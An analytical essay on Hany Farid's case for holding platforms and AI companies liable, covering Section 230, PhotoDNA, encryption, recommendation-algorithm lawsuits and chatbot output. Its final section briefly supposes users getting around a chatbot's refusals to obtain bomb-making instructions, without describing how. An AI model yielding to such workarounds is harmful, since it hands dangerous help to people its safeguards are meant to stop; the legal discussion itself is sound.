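# Hany Farid's case for holding platforms and AI companies legally liable

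## Section 230, PhotoDNA and Farid's first case against the platforms, 1996–2019

Hany Farid is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He works on digital forensics, image analysis and human perception, according to the biography attached to his testimony *Disinformation Online and a Country in Crisis* (2020). He helped build PhotoDNA, software that online services use to recognise known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He has since argued before Congress and in the press that technology companies escape responsibility for harms they could foresee, and that they should be held responsible for unsafe services as other industries are for unsafe products.

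In the United States, the main legal obstacle to holding platforms liable is Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online services from many lawsuits over what their users post. Farid does not want to abolish the law, but he thinks it has come to excuse too much.

### What Section 230 protects

In the early 1990s, an online service that moderated its users' posts could face greater liability than one that did not. A New York court treated Prodigy, which screened its message boards, as the publisher of a user's defamatory post, while CompuServe, which did no screening, had escaped a similar claim. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, told a House hearing in October 2019 that this disparity helped give rise to Section 230 (McSherry 2019, in *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*).

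Congress answered with two protections, both in subsection (c) of *47 U.S.C. § 230(c)-(e)* (1996). Paragraph (c)(1) bars courts from treating a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A website is therefore generally not liable for a libellous letter that a reader posts, although a newspaper that printed the same letter could be. Paragraph (c)(2) protects a service that acts "in good faith" to restrict material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. The protection in (c)(1) does not depend on the service moderating anything, and Farid and other reformers want to close that gap.

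As McSherry set out, Section 230 gives no protection against federal criminal prosecution, intellectual property claims, or claims under communications privacy law and certain sex trafficking laws. It does block many civil suits, and prosecutions under state law, that rest on third-party content. But a service loses that protection when it helps to create what is unlawful. Jennifer Bennett, an appellate lawyer, explained this test of material contribution at a 2023 hearing printed as the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-33*, using the example of a housing site that makes landlords choose which races they will accept. If a landlord then posts a "whites only" listing, the site has contributed to what makes the listing illegal.

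A company that loses Section 230 immunity can still win the case. Companies usually raise Section 230 at the start, in a motion to dismiss the suit before either side has gathered evidence. If the motion fails, the plaintiff still has to prove every element of the claim, and the company keeps its other defences, including the First Amendment. Defenders of the law reply that the lawsuit itself is the burden. At the October 2019 hearing (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, transcript, 2021), McSherry called a reasonableness standard "terrifying" from a litigator's point of view, because small businesses would have to pay for years of argument over what counts as reasonable.

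### What a plaintiff would have to prove

Farid told the same hearing that he was a mathematician by training and not a lawyer, but the comparison he draws is to product liability law, which holds makers and sellers responsible for injuries caused by defective products. A plaintiff must show that the thing is a product, that it was defective, that the defect caused the injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. Several of these are harder to show for online services. American courts have often declined to treat information and ideas as products, and the injury frequently also depends on the actions of a third person, such as the user who committed the crime.

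A claim can rest on negligence or strict liability. To prove negligence, the plaintiff must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a seller can be liable for a defective product even if it took every possible care. The difference narrows when the defect is in the design, and therefore in every copy, because many courts then require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

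The classic statement of reasonable care comes from Judge Learned Hand, in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings. Call the cost of a precaution *B*, the probability of the accident without it *P*, and the size of the loss *L*. A party is negligent if it omits the precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a $1 million precaution would remove a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $500 million loss. The expected loss is $5 million, so a reasonable company pays for the precaution. If the precaution only lowered the risk, the company would compare its cost with the reduction in expected loss. Courts seldom have figures this exact, and the harm in a child abuse case can't be reduced to dollars. Still, the formula shows why it helps a plaintiff to have evidence that the company knew of the danger and that a workable remedy was cheap. Farid's history of PhotoDNA is relevant to both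 points, although he did not present it as a legal proof.

### Five years of inaction, then a tool within a year

Farid gave his fullest early account of that history in his written testimony, *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, in October 2019. By the mid-1990s, he writes, law enforcement had reduced CSAM so much that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of it, thought the problem was close to solved, but the internet reversed this progress. In 2003 Attorney General John Ashcroft called in executives of the leading technology firms and asked them to propose a solution, but Farid writes that the companies "did nothing" over the next five years.

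In 2008 Microsoft invited Farid to a yearly meeting of about a dozen companies to help explain why there was still no solution. Within a year, he and Microsoft's researchers developed and deployed PhotoDNA, which Microsoft licensed for free. In *Platform Accountability*, his written answers to the Senate, Farid (2023) recalls that it still took "years of pressure, begging, and pleading" before many services adopted it, and some never did.

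He concludes from this that the companies had lacked the will, since the technology was within reach. He says that, in his opinion, they feared that once they had shown they could remove CSAM efficiently, they would have no excuse for leaving up other harmful material. As further evidence, he points out that the same companies took down copyright infringements, for which the Digital Millennium Copyright Act exposed them to liability, and legal adult pornography, which would have driven away advertisers.

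The speed of the work is good evidence that a remedy was feasible by 2008. It is weaker evidence about motive, since firms can fail to act through inattention or poor coordination as well as fear. That weakness matters little for a negligence claim, because a plaintiff need only show that a reasonable company would have acted. A bigger difficulty is that federal law required the companies to report abuse images they discovered but not to search for them, as Representative Robert Latta noted at the House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing.

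### How the matching works, and how well

PhotoDNA relies on robust hashing. An ordinary cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. It changes completely if a single pixel changes, so merely resaving a picture prevents a match. A robust hash changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly. PhotoDNA converts an image to shades of grey at a standard size, divides it into a grid and measures how brightness varies within each cell, and these measurements form a fingerprint. The service compares each new upload's fingerprint with a stored list of fingerprints from images that people have already identified as CSAM. If two are close enough, the service can block the upload and report it.

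In 2018 NCMEC's CyberTipline received nearly 18 million reports, covering over 45 million pieces of identified material, and Farid credits PhotoDNA with more than 95% of them. This is strong evidence that the tool worked at scale, but it doesn't measure how much abuse material went undetected, because a service that looks mainly for known images will mainly report those.

Farid compared PhotoDNA with the artificial intelligence that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had promised Congress in 2018 as the future of moderation. Facebook had recently demonstrated a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, that could tell broccoli from marijuana with 91% accuracy. Facebook received about a billion uploads a day at the time, so a 9% error rate would mean 90 million mistakes daily. Farid put PhotoDNA's expected error rate at about 1 in 50 billion, or one mistake every 50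 days at the same volume. The two rates differ by a factor of 4.5 billion, which is why he said AI would have to improve by "nine orders of magnitude".

The arithmetic is right, but the second figure is an expected rate, and Farid did not specify whether it applies to each upload or to each comparison between an upload and one stored fingerprint. If it applies to each comparison, a list of a million fingerprints would produce around 20,000 false matches a day instead of one every 50 days. A low rate of false matches also does not measure how many altered copies go undetected.

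The two programs also did different jobs. PhotoDNA recognises pictures that someone has already judged, whereas a classifier has to assess pictures nobody has seen. Farid made this distinction himself at the hearing, telling Latta that fingerprinting known material had been well understood for over a decade, but that catching something like the video of the 2019 Christchurch mosque shootings on its first upload was "incredibly difficult". His charge that only the will was lacking is therefore much stronger for known images than for new ones. The 91% figure describes one system in 2019 and is no guide to what image models can do in 2026.

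Farid overreached when he told the hearing that no tool in the previous decade had gone beyond PhotoDNA. Katherine Oyama of Google answered that her company had built CSAI Match, which fingerprints abuse videos, and a newer Content Safety API, which had made identifying such material seven times faster. In his 2023 answers, Farid made the narrower, more defensible complaint that the industry as a whole had still not deployed an equivalent of PhotoDNA for video.

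### Over-removal and the advertising argument

In 2019 Farid asked the House for a limited change to Section 230. He said it should be "a privilege, not a right", available to companies that could show reasonable moderation. The law professor Danielle Citron had brought draft language to that effect. Farid also wanted exceptions for small platforms, so that new rules would not entrench the largest ones. A year later, in *Additional Questions for the Record*, Farid (2020) wrote that neither he nor anyone he knew proposed eliminating the law.

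McSherry's main objection was that even a limited change would lead services to remove lawful speech. A platform with millions of users cannot pick out every unlawful post, so under threat of liability it removes whole categories. Her evidence was FOSTA, a 2018 law that cut back Section 230 for content connected with sex trafficking and prostitution. Craigslist responded by closing its personal ads altogether. She added that automated filters are bad at judging context. A joint investigation by EFF and two human rights groups estimated that YouTube had removed at least 206,077 videos documenting rights violations in Syria between 2011 and 2019, including 381 of airstrikes on hospitals and other medical facilities. At the hearing she also warned that a duty to investigate every complaint would let people silence an opponent by flooding a service with complaints.

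In *Additional Questions for the Record*, Farid (2019) called the slippery-slope argument "lazy". He wrote that EFF and others had predicted PhotoDNA would lead services to remove other content, and that it had not. At the hearing, he granted that moderators would make mistakes but said services were "way, way undermoderating", and he weighed wrongful removals against the 45 million pieces of content reported to NCMEC.

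This answers only part of McSherry's case. PhotoDNA compares pictures with a list of material that is illegal in any setting, while her examples concern material whose lawfulness depends on who posts it and why. The 45 million figure counts pieces that services found and reported, so it shows how much abuse material people were sharing but not how much the companies missed.

In 2023 Farid added evidence from Germany, where a 2018 law, NetzDG, required platforms to respond quickly to reports of illegal content. He wrote that no evidence of over-moderation or burdensome costs had emerged. His source was the Counter Extremism Project, an advocacy group that he has served as senior adviser, so the finding needs independent support. He had a better precedent on small firms in the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts heavier duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

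TechFreedom, a Washington think tank, raised a different objection. It argued in a letter to the committee that companies that depend on advertising have more reason to remove objectionable material, because advertisers shun it. Asked about this, Farid replied that "all evidence is to the contrary". He wrote that YouTube had acted against predators only after more than three advertising boycotts led by Disney over several years, and even then only partly. Advertisers, he wrote, mostly care about the return on their money, and the business rewards whatever keeps people watching. He later developed that last point into his argument about recommendation algorithms.

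His own examples are mixed evidence, however. The boycotts did eventually get YouTube to act, and he attributes the removal of adult pornography to the fear of losing advertisers. Advertising seems to be a real incentive where a brand can see its name beside the offending material, but a weak one elsewhere, most obviously in private messages. Most CyberTipline reports came from Facebook's messaging services.

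### Encryption and the EARN IT Act

In 2019 Zuckerberg announced that those messaging services would adopt end-to-end encryption, under which only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so PhotoDNA could no longer check images on Facebook's servers. Erica Portnoy of EFF likened police access to a camera in every living room; Farid replied that a living room is private but not absolutely so, since police may enter with a warrant. He proposed two ways to keep checking images. One was homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate a fingerprint from an encrypted image without decrypting it. The other was to compute the fingerprint on the sender's device and send it alongside the encrypted message, and he maintained that nobody could extract identifying information from it. Security researchers have particularly attacked the second idea. Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and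 a dozen colleagues argued in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021) that software able to search a phone for one list of images can search for any list a government demands, and that offenders would find ways round it. In the same year the researcher Anish Athalye reconstructed blurry thumbnails from PhotoDNA fingerprints, which undercuts Farid's claim. Apple announced scanning on its devices in 2021 and dropped the plan in 2022, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, began making end-to-end encryption the default in Messenger in December 2023. In 2026 a service that cannot read its users' messages must still either check images on their devices or forgo checking the messages' content.

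The dispute continued over the EARN IT Act, a bill to remove Section 230 immunity for claims over CSAM. Farid publicly backed the amended version, which opened companies to federal civil claims and to both civil and criminal cases under state law. In a *Wired* article, which the Counter Extremism Project (2020) dates to 5 July 2020, he called the bill "the culmination of years of cajoling, pleading, and threatening the technology sector". He also called it "a reasonable and sensible first step", according to a longer extract in the Counter Extremism Project's *Tech Giants Oppose Measure Strengthening Regulation Of Online Child Sex Abuse* (2020).

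The Senate Judiciary Committee had approved that version 22 to 0, according to its *Graham, Blumenthal on Judiciary Committee's Unanimous Approval of the EARN IT Act* (2020). It included an amendment by Senator Patrick Leahy, which Stanford CIS (2020) said offered "some protections for encryption". Critics thought these protections were too weak. When senators reintroduced the bill in 2023, TechFreedom (2023) pointed out that encryption could not by itself be grounds for liability, but courts could still weigh it as evidence for other claims. Federal CSAM statutes require actual knowledge, while state laws may require only recklessness or negligence. A jury in such a state might have to decide whether offering strong encryption was a failure of reasonable care. Neither the 2020 nor the 2023 bill became law.

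## From harmful content to faulty design: recommendation algorithms in Congress and the courts, 2020–2026

The EARN IT Act dealt with material that services failed to find or remove. While senators were still working on it, Farid had begun to criticise how platforms choose what to show people next. In his June 2020 testimony to the House, he argued that Zuckerberg's reluctance to be "the arbiter of truth" missed the point, because social media companies already decide what is relevant whenever they recommend something to users. He wanted the debate to turn from removal to "algorithmic amplification". His example was Snap, the company behind Snapchat, which had just announced that it would stop promoting accounts linked to people who incite racial violence, without necessarily taking those accounts down.

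This shift makes the free-speech objection easier to answer, since a post that a company stops recommending stays online. The objection still applies, though, because Farid asked companies to favour trusted, respectful and unifying material, and someone has to decide what qualifies. In 2020 he had not yet framed recommendation as a product defect, and the remedies he listed were broad: better corporate leadership, more competition, regulation, public education and pressure from advertisers.

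His evidence included an April 2020 survey in which he and two colleagues asked 500 Americans about 20 false and 20 true statements on COVID-19. People who relied mainly on social media for news believed 1.41 times as many of the false statements as people with another main source. That doesn't show that social media caused the difference, because people inclined to such beliefs may also prefer social media. The gap was wider between political groups, with respondents on the right believing 2.15 times as many false statements as those on the left.

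### What the YouTube study measured

His other evidence concerned YouTube, which had announced in January 2019 that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) checked this in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*. They started from the 250 most-subscribed English-language channels, followed YouTube's recommendations outward to 12,000 channels, and kept about 1,100 that carried news and information. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they collected the first 20 videos YouTube recommended after the newest video on each channel. They analysed more than 8 million recommendations.

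A classifier then estimated how likely each of the day's 1,000 most recommended videos was to be conspiratorial. The researchers had trained it on videos that, for example, explained events as secret plots or made claims nobody could disprove. In a test on 340 videos that a person had labelled, 78% of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial, and it caught 86% of the conspiratorial ones. Viewers' comments made up almost two-thirds of the weighting in its score, so it could flag a sober video that attracted conspiracy theorists. The researchers acknowledge that it sometimes flagged debunkings, and they adjusted their estimates for such false alarms.

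By this measure, conspiracy videos made up almost 10% of recommendations in late 2018 and briefly fell to 3% in early June 2019. Farid told the House a year later that the share had since stayed between 3% and 5%, rising steadily from March 2020. When each recommendation is weighted by the views of the video it appeared beside, the share rebounded after May 2019 and by February 2020 was only 40% lower than when YouTube announced the change.

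The most useful finding for a liability case is how selectively YouTube had acted. Ten channels that supplied over 20% of conspiratorial recommendations before April 2019 later supplied less than 0.5%. Five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, went from under 0.5% to 25%. The team found no conspiratorial recommendations about the new coronavirus, although YouTube hosted many such videos. They concluded that deciding what to demote was more a question of policy than of technology. In a negligence suit, that would help show that the company had a workable precaution.

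The study provides much less information about individual viewers, because the researchers collected recommendations without a viewing history and so never saw personalised ones. They recorded what YouTube offered, not what anyone watched or came to believe. They expected people with a history of watching conspiracy videos to be recommended more of them, but did not measure how many more.

Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), in *Algorithmic Extremism*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a similar method. They grouped 816 political channels by outlook and estimated how recommendations flowed between the groups, again for an anonymous viewer. The recommendations flowed towards mainstream and partisan news, and channels they classed as conspiracist or white identitarian received almost none. They took this to refute the claim that YouTube's algorithm radicalises people. McCann, in *A critique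 of “Algorithmic Extremism”*, objected that their data covered only people new to the site, whereas recommendation algorithms are meant to adapt to the viewer. The same objection applies to the study Farid co-wrote.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Faddoul and colleagues classified videos while Ledwich and Zaitsev classified channels. A conspiratorial video on Fox News's channel would raise the percentage Faddoul's team reported, but Ledwich and Zaitsev would count it as traffic to a mainstream outlet.

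Later, for *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2023), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020. Among participants who did not already subscribe to "alternative" or extremist channels, only 3% watched a video from one of them through a recommendation. But when people were already watching an extremist video, 41% of the recommendations beside it led to another. For *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), researchers compared bots that copied real users' viewing with bots that followed rules such as always taking the recommendation. Relying on recommendations alone led, on average, to less partisan viewing. However, *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* describes an experiment with personalised accounts in which YouTube promoted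 extreme content to accounts that had interacted with far-right material.

Taken together, this work undercuts Farid's statement to the Senate in 2023 that YouTube's recommendations prioritise "increasingly more bizarre and dangerous rabbit holes". He cited the YouTube study as support, but Faddoul and colleagues had accepted that YouTube, overall, no longer recommended videos more conspiratorial than the one just watched. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that recommendations keep giving people more of what they have already shown interest in. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), an audit of TikTok, accounts that engaged with mental-health videos soon had feeds full of them, including material on suicide and self-harm, whether their first searches had expressed distress or asked for help. Accounts that avoided such videos saw far fewer.

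Even a rare effect can harm many people on a service with two billion users, and a low average risk does not defeat an individual lawsuit. But the plaintiff would need evidence of what the service recommended to a particular person and what harm resulted.

### The product argument of 2023

In March 2023 Farid testified to a Senate subcommittee that was considering changes to Section 230. By then Farid had recast the complaint about amplification as one about product safety. His argument runs as follows:

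1. Section 230 protects companies from liability for hosting what users post, and it should continue to do so.
2. Recommending is a separate act. YouTube could store videos, play them and let people search for them without suggesting another one. It added recommendations to keep people watching and so sell more advertising.
3. YouTube knew, or should have known, that this feature was leading to harm.
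4. A claim about the feature therefore concerns the design of the company's own product, and Section 230 should not prevent a court from hearing it.

The second step depends on a distinction between search and recommendation, which Farid explained at a hearing transcribed in Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*. A search company wants to supply the relevant results that a user is looking for. But when someone opens a link to one video, the company recommends others they didn't ask for because it wants to make the service "sticky". Farid added that recommendations account for 70% of the videos people watch on YouTube.

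The difference between content a user asked for and content a platform recommended is real, but often one of degree. A person who subscribes to a channel or opens a feed has asked for something, even if not for a particular video, and search engines also rank results and sell advertising. The statute also poses a problem for Farid, because its definitions cover services whose software will "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". Google relied on that wording when it defended its recommendations before the Supreme Court.

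On the third step, Farid said that the companies' internal studies showed that engagement rose as content came closer to being illegal. YouTube had argued that its algorithm was neutral because it worked the same way for cat videos and videos from the terrorist group ISIS. Farid answered that if YouTube could not tell the two apart, it had designed the feature negligently and should withdraw it until it was safe. His own research suggests a stronger argument, that YouTube could identify much of the harmful material and chose to demote only some of it.

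### What Lemmon v. Snap decided

Farid's model for such a claim was *Lemmon v. Snap*. Snapchat's Speed Filter displayed a user's speed over a photo or video. In 2017 three young men died in a car crash in Wisconsin shortly after one of them had used the filter to record the car travelling at 123 miles an hour. The parents sued Snap for negligent design, alleging that the app's trophies, streaks and social recognition had encouraged users to believe it would reward them for high speeds.

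A district court dismissed the case under Section 230, but in 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed. The judges reasoned that the parents were suing Snap as a product designer, and that its duty to make a reasonably safe product was separate from its role as a publisher. Snap had built the filter and the reward system itself, and the claim did not depend on what, if anything, the young men had posted.

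The appeals court decided only that Section 230 did not bar the suit. It did not find that the filter was defective or had caused the crash, and it left the rest of the case to the lower court. It also said the parents could not hold Snap liable for publishing other users' speeding videos, even if those videos had encouraged the young men to drive fast. Farid did not mention this limit to the Senate. Snap withdrew the filter after the ruling.

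### Why Gonzalez was harder

That limit is the main difficulty in extending *Lemmon* to *Gonzalez v. Google*, the case then before the Supreme Court. Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, died in the 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris. Her family alleged that YouTube had aided ISIS by recommending the group's videos.

The Speed Filter would invite speeding whatever Snapchat's users posted, but if YouTube held only cat videos, the same recommendation software could not radicalise anyone. The alleged danger comes from the content of the recommended videos, so a jury could hardly judge the design without judging the videos. Farid could reply that manufacturers are often liable for how their products handle dangerous things that other people supply. A water filter that lets lead through is defective, even though its maker did not put the lead in the water. That is a reasonable argument in ordinary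 product liability law, but Section 230 protects online companies from liability for other people's information, and makers of water filters have no similar protection.

Jennifer Bennett offered the subcommittee a test from *Henderson v. Public Data*, a case she had argued. Under that ruling, a claim treats a company as a publisher if it seeks to hold the company liable for spreading improper information. The Snapchat claim clearly does not do this, while a claim over recommended ISIS videos probably does. The family would then have to show material contribution, meaning that YouTube helped create what was unlawful about the videos. Farid used similar words when he called recommendations design decisions that "materially contribute to the product's safety", but the legal test concerns contribution to what makes the content unlawful, not to the product's safety.

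On 18 May 2023, in the related case *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Supreme Court held unanimously that the companies had not knowingly aided a terrorist attack by hosting ISIS material and recommending it through algorithms that treated all content alike. The Court sent *Gonzalez* back to the lower court without interpreting Section 230, because the complaint appeared to state little or no valid claim. Farid considered the algorithms' neutrality negligent, but it helped the companies because aiding and abetting requires knowing assistance, not just negligence.

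### The cost of letting cases proceed

Defenders of Section 230, such as the lawyer Jess Miers, argue that recommending is part of publishing. A newspaper editor decides what goes on the front page, and a service with millions of posts has to put them in some order. Farid responds by distinguishing search from recommendation. This distinction shows that YouTube could operate without recommendations, but not that recommending falls outside publishing, because a newspaper could also do without a front page.

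Mike Masnick, who founded the technology news site Techdirt, shares McSherry's concern about the cost of litigation and sees the law's main value in ending weak suits before either side has to gather evidence. Farid called it "self-serving fear mongering" to warn that liability for design would destroy the internet. His reply addresses the most extreme prediction but not Masnick's point about cost. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at the University of Miami, gave a better answer at the same hearing. She argued that gathering evidence benefits the public because it brings out internal documents that otherwise emerge only through whistleblowers and journalists.

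Andrew Sullivan, who headed the non-profit Internet Society, said the largest companies would survive new liability, but a church website with a discussion page could face the same lawsuits with less money. Farid replied, "Small platforms have small problems." He added that small companies in Europe had complied easily with stricter laws.

The reply is flawed because a small company can still do great harm. Senator Dick Durbin had opened the hearing with Kristen Bride, whose son died by suicide after being bullied on Yolo, an anonymous messaging app. Yolo had about ten staff and, according to the Ninth Circuit, some ten million daily users. In 2024 that court let the family sue Yolo for breaking its promise to unmask bullies, but held that Section 230 barred their product liability claims. So even the court that decided *Lemmon* does not accept every claim that a plaintiff describes as one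 about design.

Farid's proposed amendment would protect Sullivan's church website better than his slogan would. It would limit immunity to claims based solely on hosting user content, so a site that only shows comments in the order they arrive would keep its protection. A site of any size that recommends posts could lose it.

Franks preferred not to write a separate rule for design because she doubted Congress could define one clearly. She would limit immunity to "speech" instead of "information", the law's current term, and deny it to services that show deliberate indifference to unlawful content or conduct. The church site would keep its immunity unless it knew about an unlawful post and ignored it. Her standard is more familiar to courts, but it would do little about the conspiracy theories and body-image videos that concern Farid, most of which are lawful. Danielle Citron's condition,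 that a service moderate reasonably, would push companies to act before a complaint arrives, but even the church site might have to prove in court that it had moderated reasonably. Of the three proposals, Farid's amendment addresses recommendation most directly, but courts would still have to decide what counts as hosting, for example whether it includes moving popular comments to the top.

### The courts and Congress since 2023

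A federal appeals court came close to Farid's position in August 2024, though through different reasoning. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson had died after attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok recommended to her. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, the Third Circuit relied on a Supreme Court decision from the previous month, which had treated a platform's curation of posts as expression protected by the First Amendment. The judges reasoned that if TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, they were not information from someone else, so Section 230 did not cover them. The court suggested that the result might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching. But the same reasoning gives TikTok a possible First Amendment defence, which a claim about a defective product would try to avoid.

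Other judges disagree. In February 2025, the Fourth Circuit held in *M.P. v. Meta* that Section 230 barred a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the gunman who murdered nine people at a Charleston church in 2015. The court regarded sorting and arranging posts as part of publishing them.

Plaintiffs have made more progress by challenging features that do not depend on any particular post. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta's and YouTube's negligence was a substantial factor in harming a young woman, known in court as KGM, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, while the companies' lawyers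 repeatedly questioned whether the evidence extended to content that Section 230 protects. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July.

The verdict gives Farid's product argument its most direct support so far. Autoplay is much closer to the Speed Filter than a recommended ISIS video is, because it can do harm by keeping a child watching, even if each video is innocuous. For the same reason, a victory on appeal would not settle whether companies are liable for recommending dangerous content.

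Deccan Chronicle's *Meta, Snap Face Major US Legal Test of Youth Social Media* (2026) described a late-October case against Meta and Snap as only the second with individual plaintiffs to reach trial. The claims again involve features such as endless scrolling, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*. State governments have also taken Meta to federal court over designs they call addictive, in a case that Law360's *Stakes Are High In Meta Bellwether Social Media Trial* valued at potentially a trillion dollars.

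In Congress, the bill closest to Farid's proposal is the Algorithm Accountability Act, which Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly introduced in November 2025. It would require large social media companies to take reasonable care in designing their recommendation algorithms, and would let people sue over foreseeable injury or death. Senators Lindsey Graham and Durbin have instead proposed to sunset Section 230, repealing it after a set period to force Congress to agree on a replacement. If Congress failed to agree, platforms would lose the protection for hosting that Farid wants to keep. Fight for the Future, on its campaign page *Bad Internet Bills*, urges voters to oppose both the sunset and the Kids Online Safety Act, which it regards as censorship.

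The children's bills have moved further, but the House and Senate disagree over whether to impose a "duty of care" on social media companies, as Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* reported in June 2026. The House has passed a package that several senators called "toothless", and a Senate committee has advanced four bills on addictive design and AI chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. In mid-November 2026, senators still hoped to attach online-safety measures to the annual defence bill, as Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*.

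## Who answers for what an AI system produces, 2023–2026

In the recommendation cases, the companies could point out that somebody else had made the video, but a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own software. At the March 2023 Senate hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked the witnesses about ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released three months earlier. Farid replied that even if platforms have immunity for third-party content, they have none for what their own AI systems generate. If ChatGPT persuades someone to harm themselves or somebody else, he said in the exchange Hendrix transcribed, "you don't have immunity. This is your content."

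Jennifer Bennett took the same view, arguing that the harm lies in what ChatGPT "might spit out", not in what people type into it. Andrew Sullivan said he broadly agreed, but described AI output as content that "somebody else has made", without saying who.

Others also thought Section 230 would not apply. Two weeks earlier, during the argument in *Gonzalez*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that an AI program writing poems or polemics does more than pick or digest content, so the law would not protect it. He was setting up a question for a lawyer, and the Court never ruled on the point. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, argued that applications such as ChatGPT "by definition, create content" (Wyden and Cox (2023)). Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had agreed on a podcast that the law doesn't apply to generative AI, as a senator reminded him in an exchange reproduced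 in Marcus's *Maybe Section 230 doesn’t shield AI companies from liability, after all*.

These opinions don't bind courts, but the wording of the law supports them. The law protects a service only from liability for information that "another" provider supplied, and it treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information as a provider.

### Henderson and the copyright dilemma

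Farid thought companies could lose protection even if their AI only edited what users had posted. In *Generative AI, Section 230 and Liability*, an interview with Hendrix (2023) later that month for the news site Tech Policy Press, he asked what would happen if a company used AI to modify content to make it more engaging, and said this was "starting to sound a lot like the Henderson case".

In 2022, the Fourth Circuit decided *Henderson v. Public Data*, a case about a company that collected court records and other public data and sold them as background reports. The plaintiffs accused it of breaking federal credit-reporting rules. Some claims concerned its procedures, such as whether it had obtained the required assurances from employers. Those claims did not treat the company as a publisher, because they did not depend on anything improper in the reports. Other claims concerned errors. The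 plaintiffs alleged that the company had replaced official descriptions of criminal charges with its own misleading summaries. The court held that if this was true, the company had materially contributed to the inaccuracy and Section 230 did not protect it.

Only the part about the summaries supports Farid's analogy, but it does so well. A company can start with other people's records and still be responsible for what it makes from them. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes a more recent case in which a court similarly treated the data broker LiveRamp as the provider of the dossiers it compiled. But a company is responsible only if its changes contribute to what is unlawful, so using AI to brighten a user's defamatory video would not be enough.

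Hendrix then raised an objection, that a model merely remixes its training data. Farid answered that companies would say exactly the opposite when artists and writers sued them for copyright infringement, and he put a dilemma to them:

- If the output is a remix of other people's work, the company might claim Section 230 protection, but it has a copyright problem.
- If the output is original, the company has a better answer to the copyright claim, but no third party supplied the content, so the company is responsible for the harm.

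"Pick which one you want," Farid said. "One way or another, you're going to be on the hook." He accepted that models sometimes reproduce training data but said they generally create something new.

The dilemma holds at the two extremes but fails for much of the range between them. Copyright protects a writer's expression, not facts or ideas. If a newspaper wrongly reports that a dentist has lost her licence and a chatbot rewords the report, the newspaper would probably have no copyright claim, but the chatbot's maker could still argue that the newspaper supplied the false information.

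A company can also copy protected work and have a defence. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco held, on the facts before them, that training a model on books was fair use. Those rulings concerned what the companies had done with the books. Section 230 immunity depends on where a particular harmful statement came from, so a company could win on fair use and still argue for immunity without contradicting itself. Losing immunity does not put a company "on the hook" either, because the plaintiff still has to prove the claim.

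Farid's argument is strongest when a model invents something. A company can hardly attribute a false accusation to its sources if none of them made it. He was also right that copyright would put pressure on the industry. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. But that money does not help people whom a chatbot has defamed or encouraged to self-harm.

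### The user as the source

Jess Miers made the fullest case against Farid's position on the same programme. She was then at the Chamber of Progress, an industry coalition whose partners include Google, Meta, Apple and Amazon. She began with Google Search, which answers a query with links and short snippets summarising each page. People have sued over the snippets, arguing that Google helped write them. According to Miers, courts have consistently sided with Google because it was summarising other people's material at a user's request.

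She argued that ChatGPT works in much the same way. It produces nothing until someone enters a prompt, and its output draws on text that other people wrote. In her view, the person who "kicks off the query" is therefore the provider of the content, and a user who finds a way to make ChatGPT explain how to build a bomb has caused that output. She warned that fewer companies would build such products without protection from liability for what users got them to produce.

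Miers compared the prompt box to a blank form on Roommates.com, the housing site behind Bennett's earlier example. But the site displayed what its users had typed into the form, while ChatGPT displays an answer that its user asked for but did not write. The law also allows for more than one provider, so a user who asks for something unlawful can share responsibility with the company. In July 2026 Techdirt reported that Elon Musk's company xAI, which people were suing over sexualised images made by its chatbot Grok, had sued a user over Grok's output. The claims against xAI and xAI's claims against the user could in principle both succeed.

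Miers conceded that calling a model's work remixing was "very reductive" as a technical description, though she thought it good enough for the law. She also accepted that if YouTube's software gave a user's harmless video a defamatory title, the victim might have a viable claim, because the title changed the video's meaning. A chatbot that invents a scandal contributes more to the defamation than software that adds a title. Her argument is more persuasive on fairness, because a user who works hard to get around a chatbot's refusals deserves much of the blame for the result. But a court can consider that when assigning fault, without giving the company immunity.

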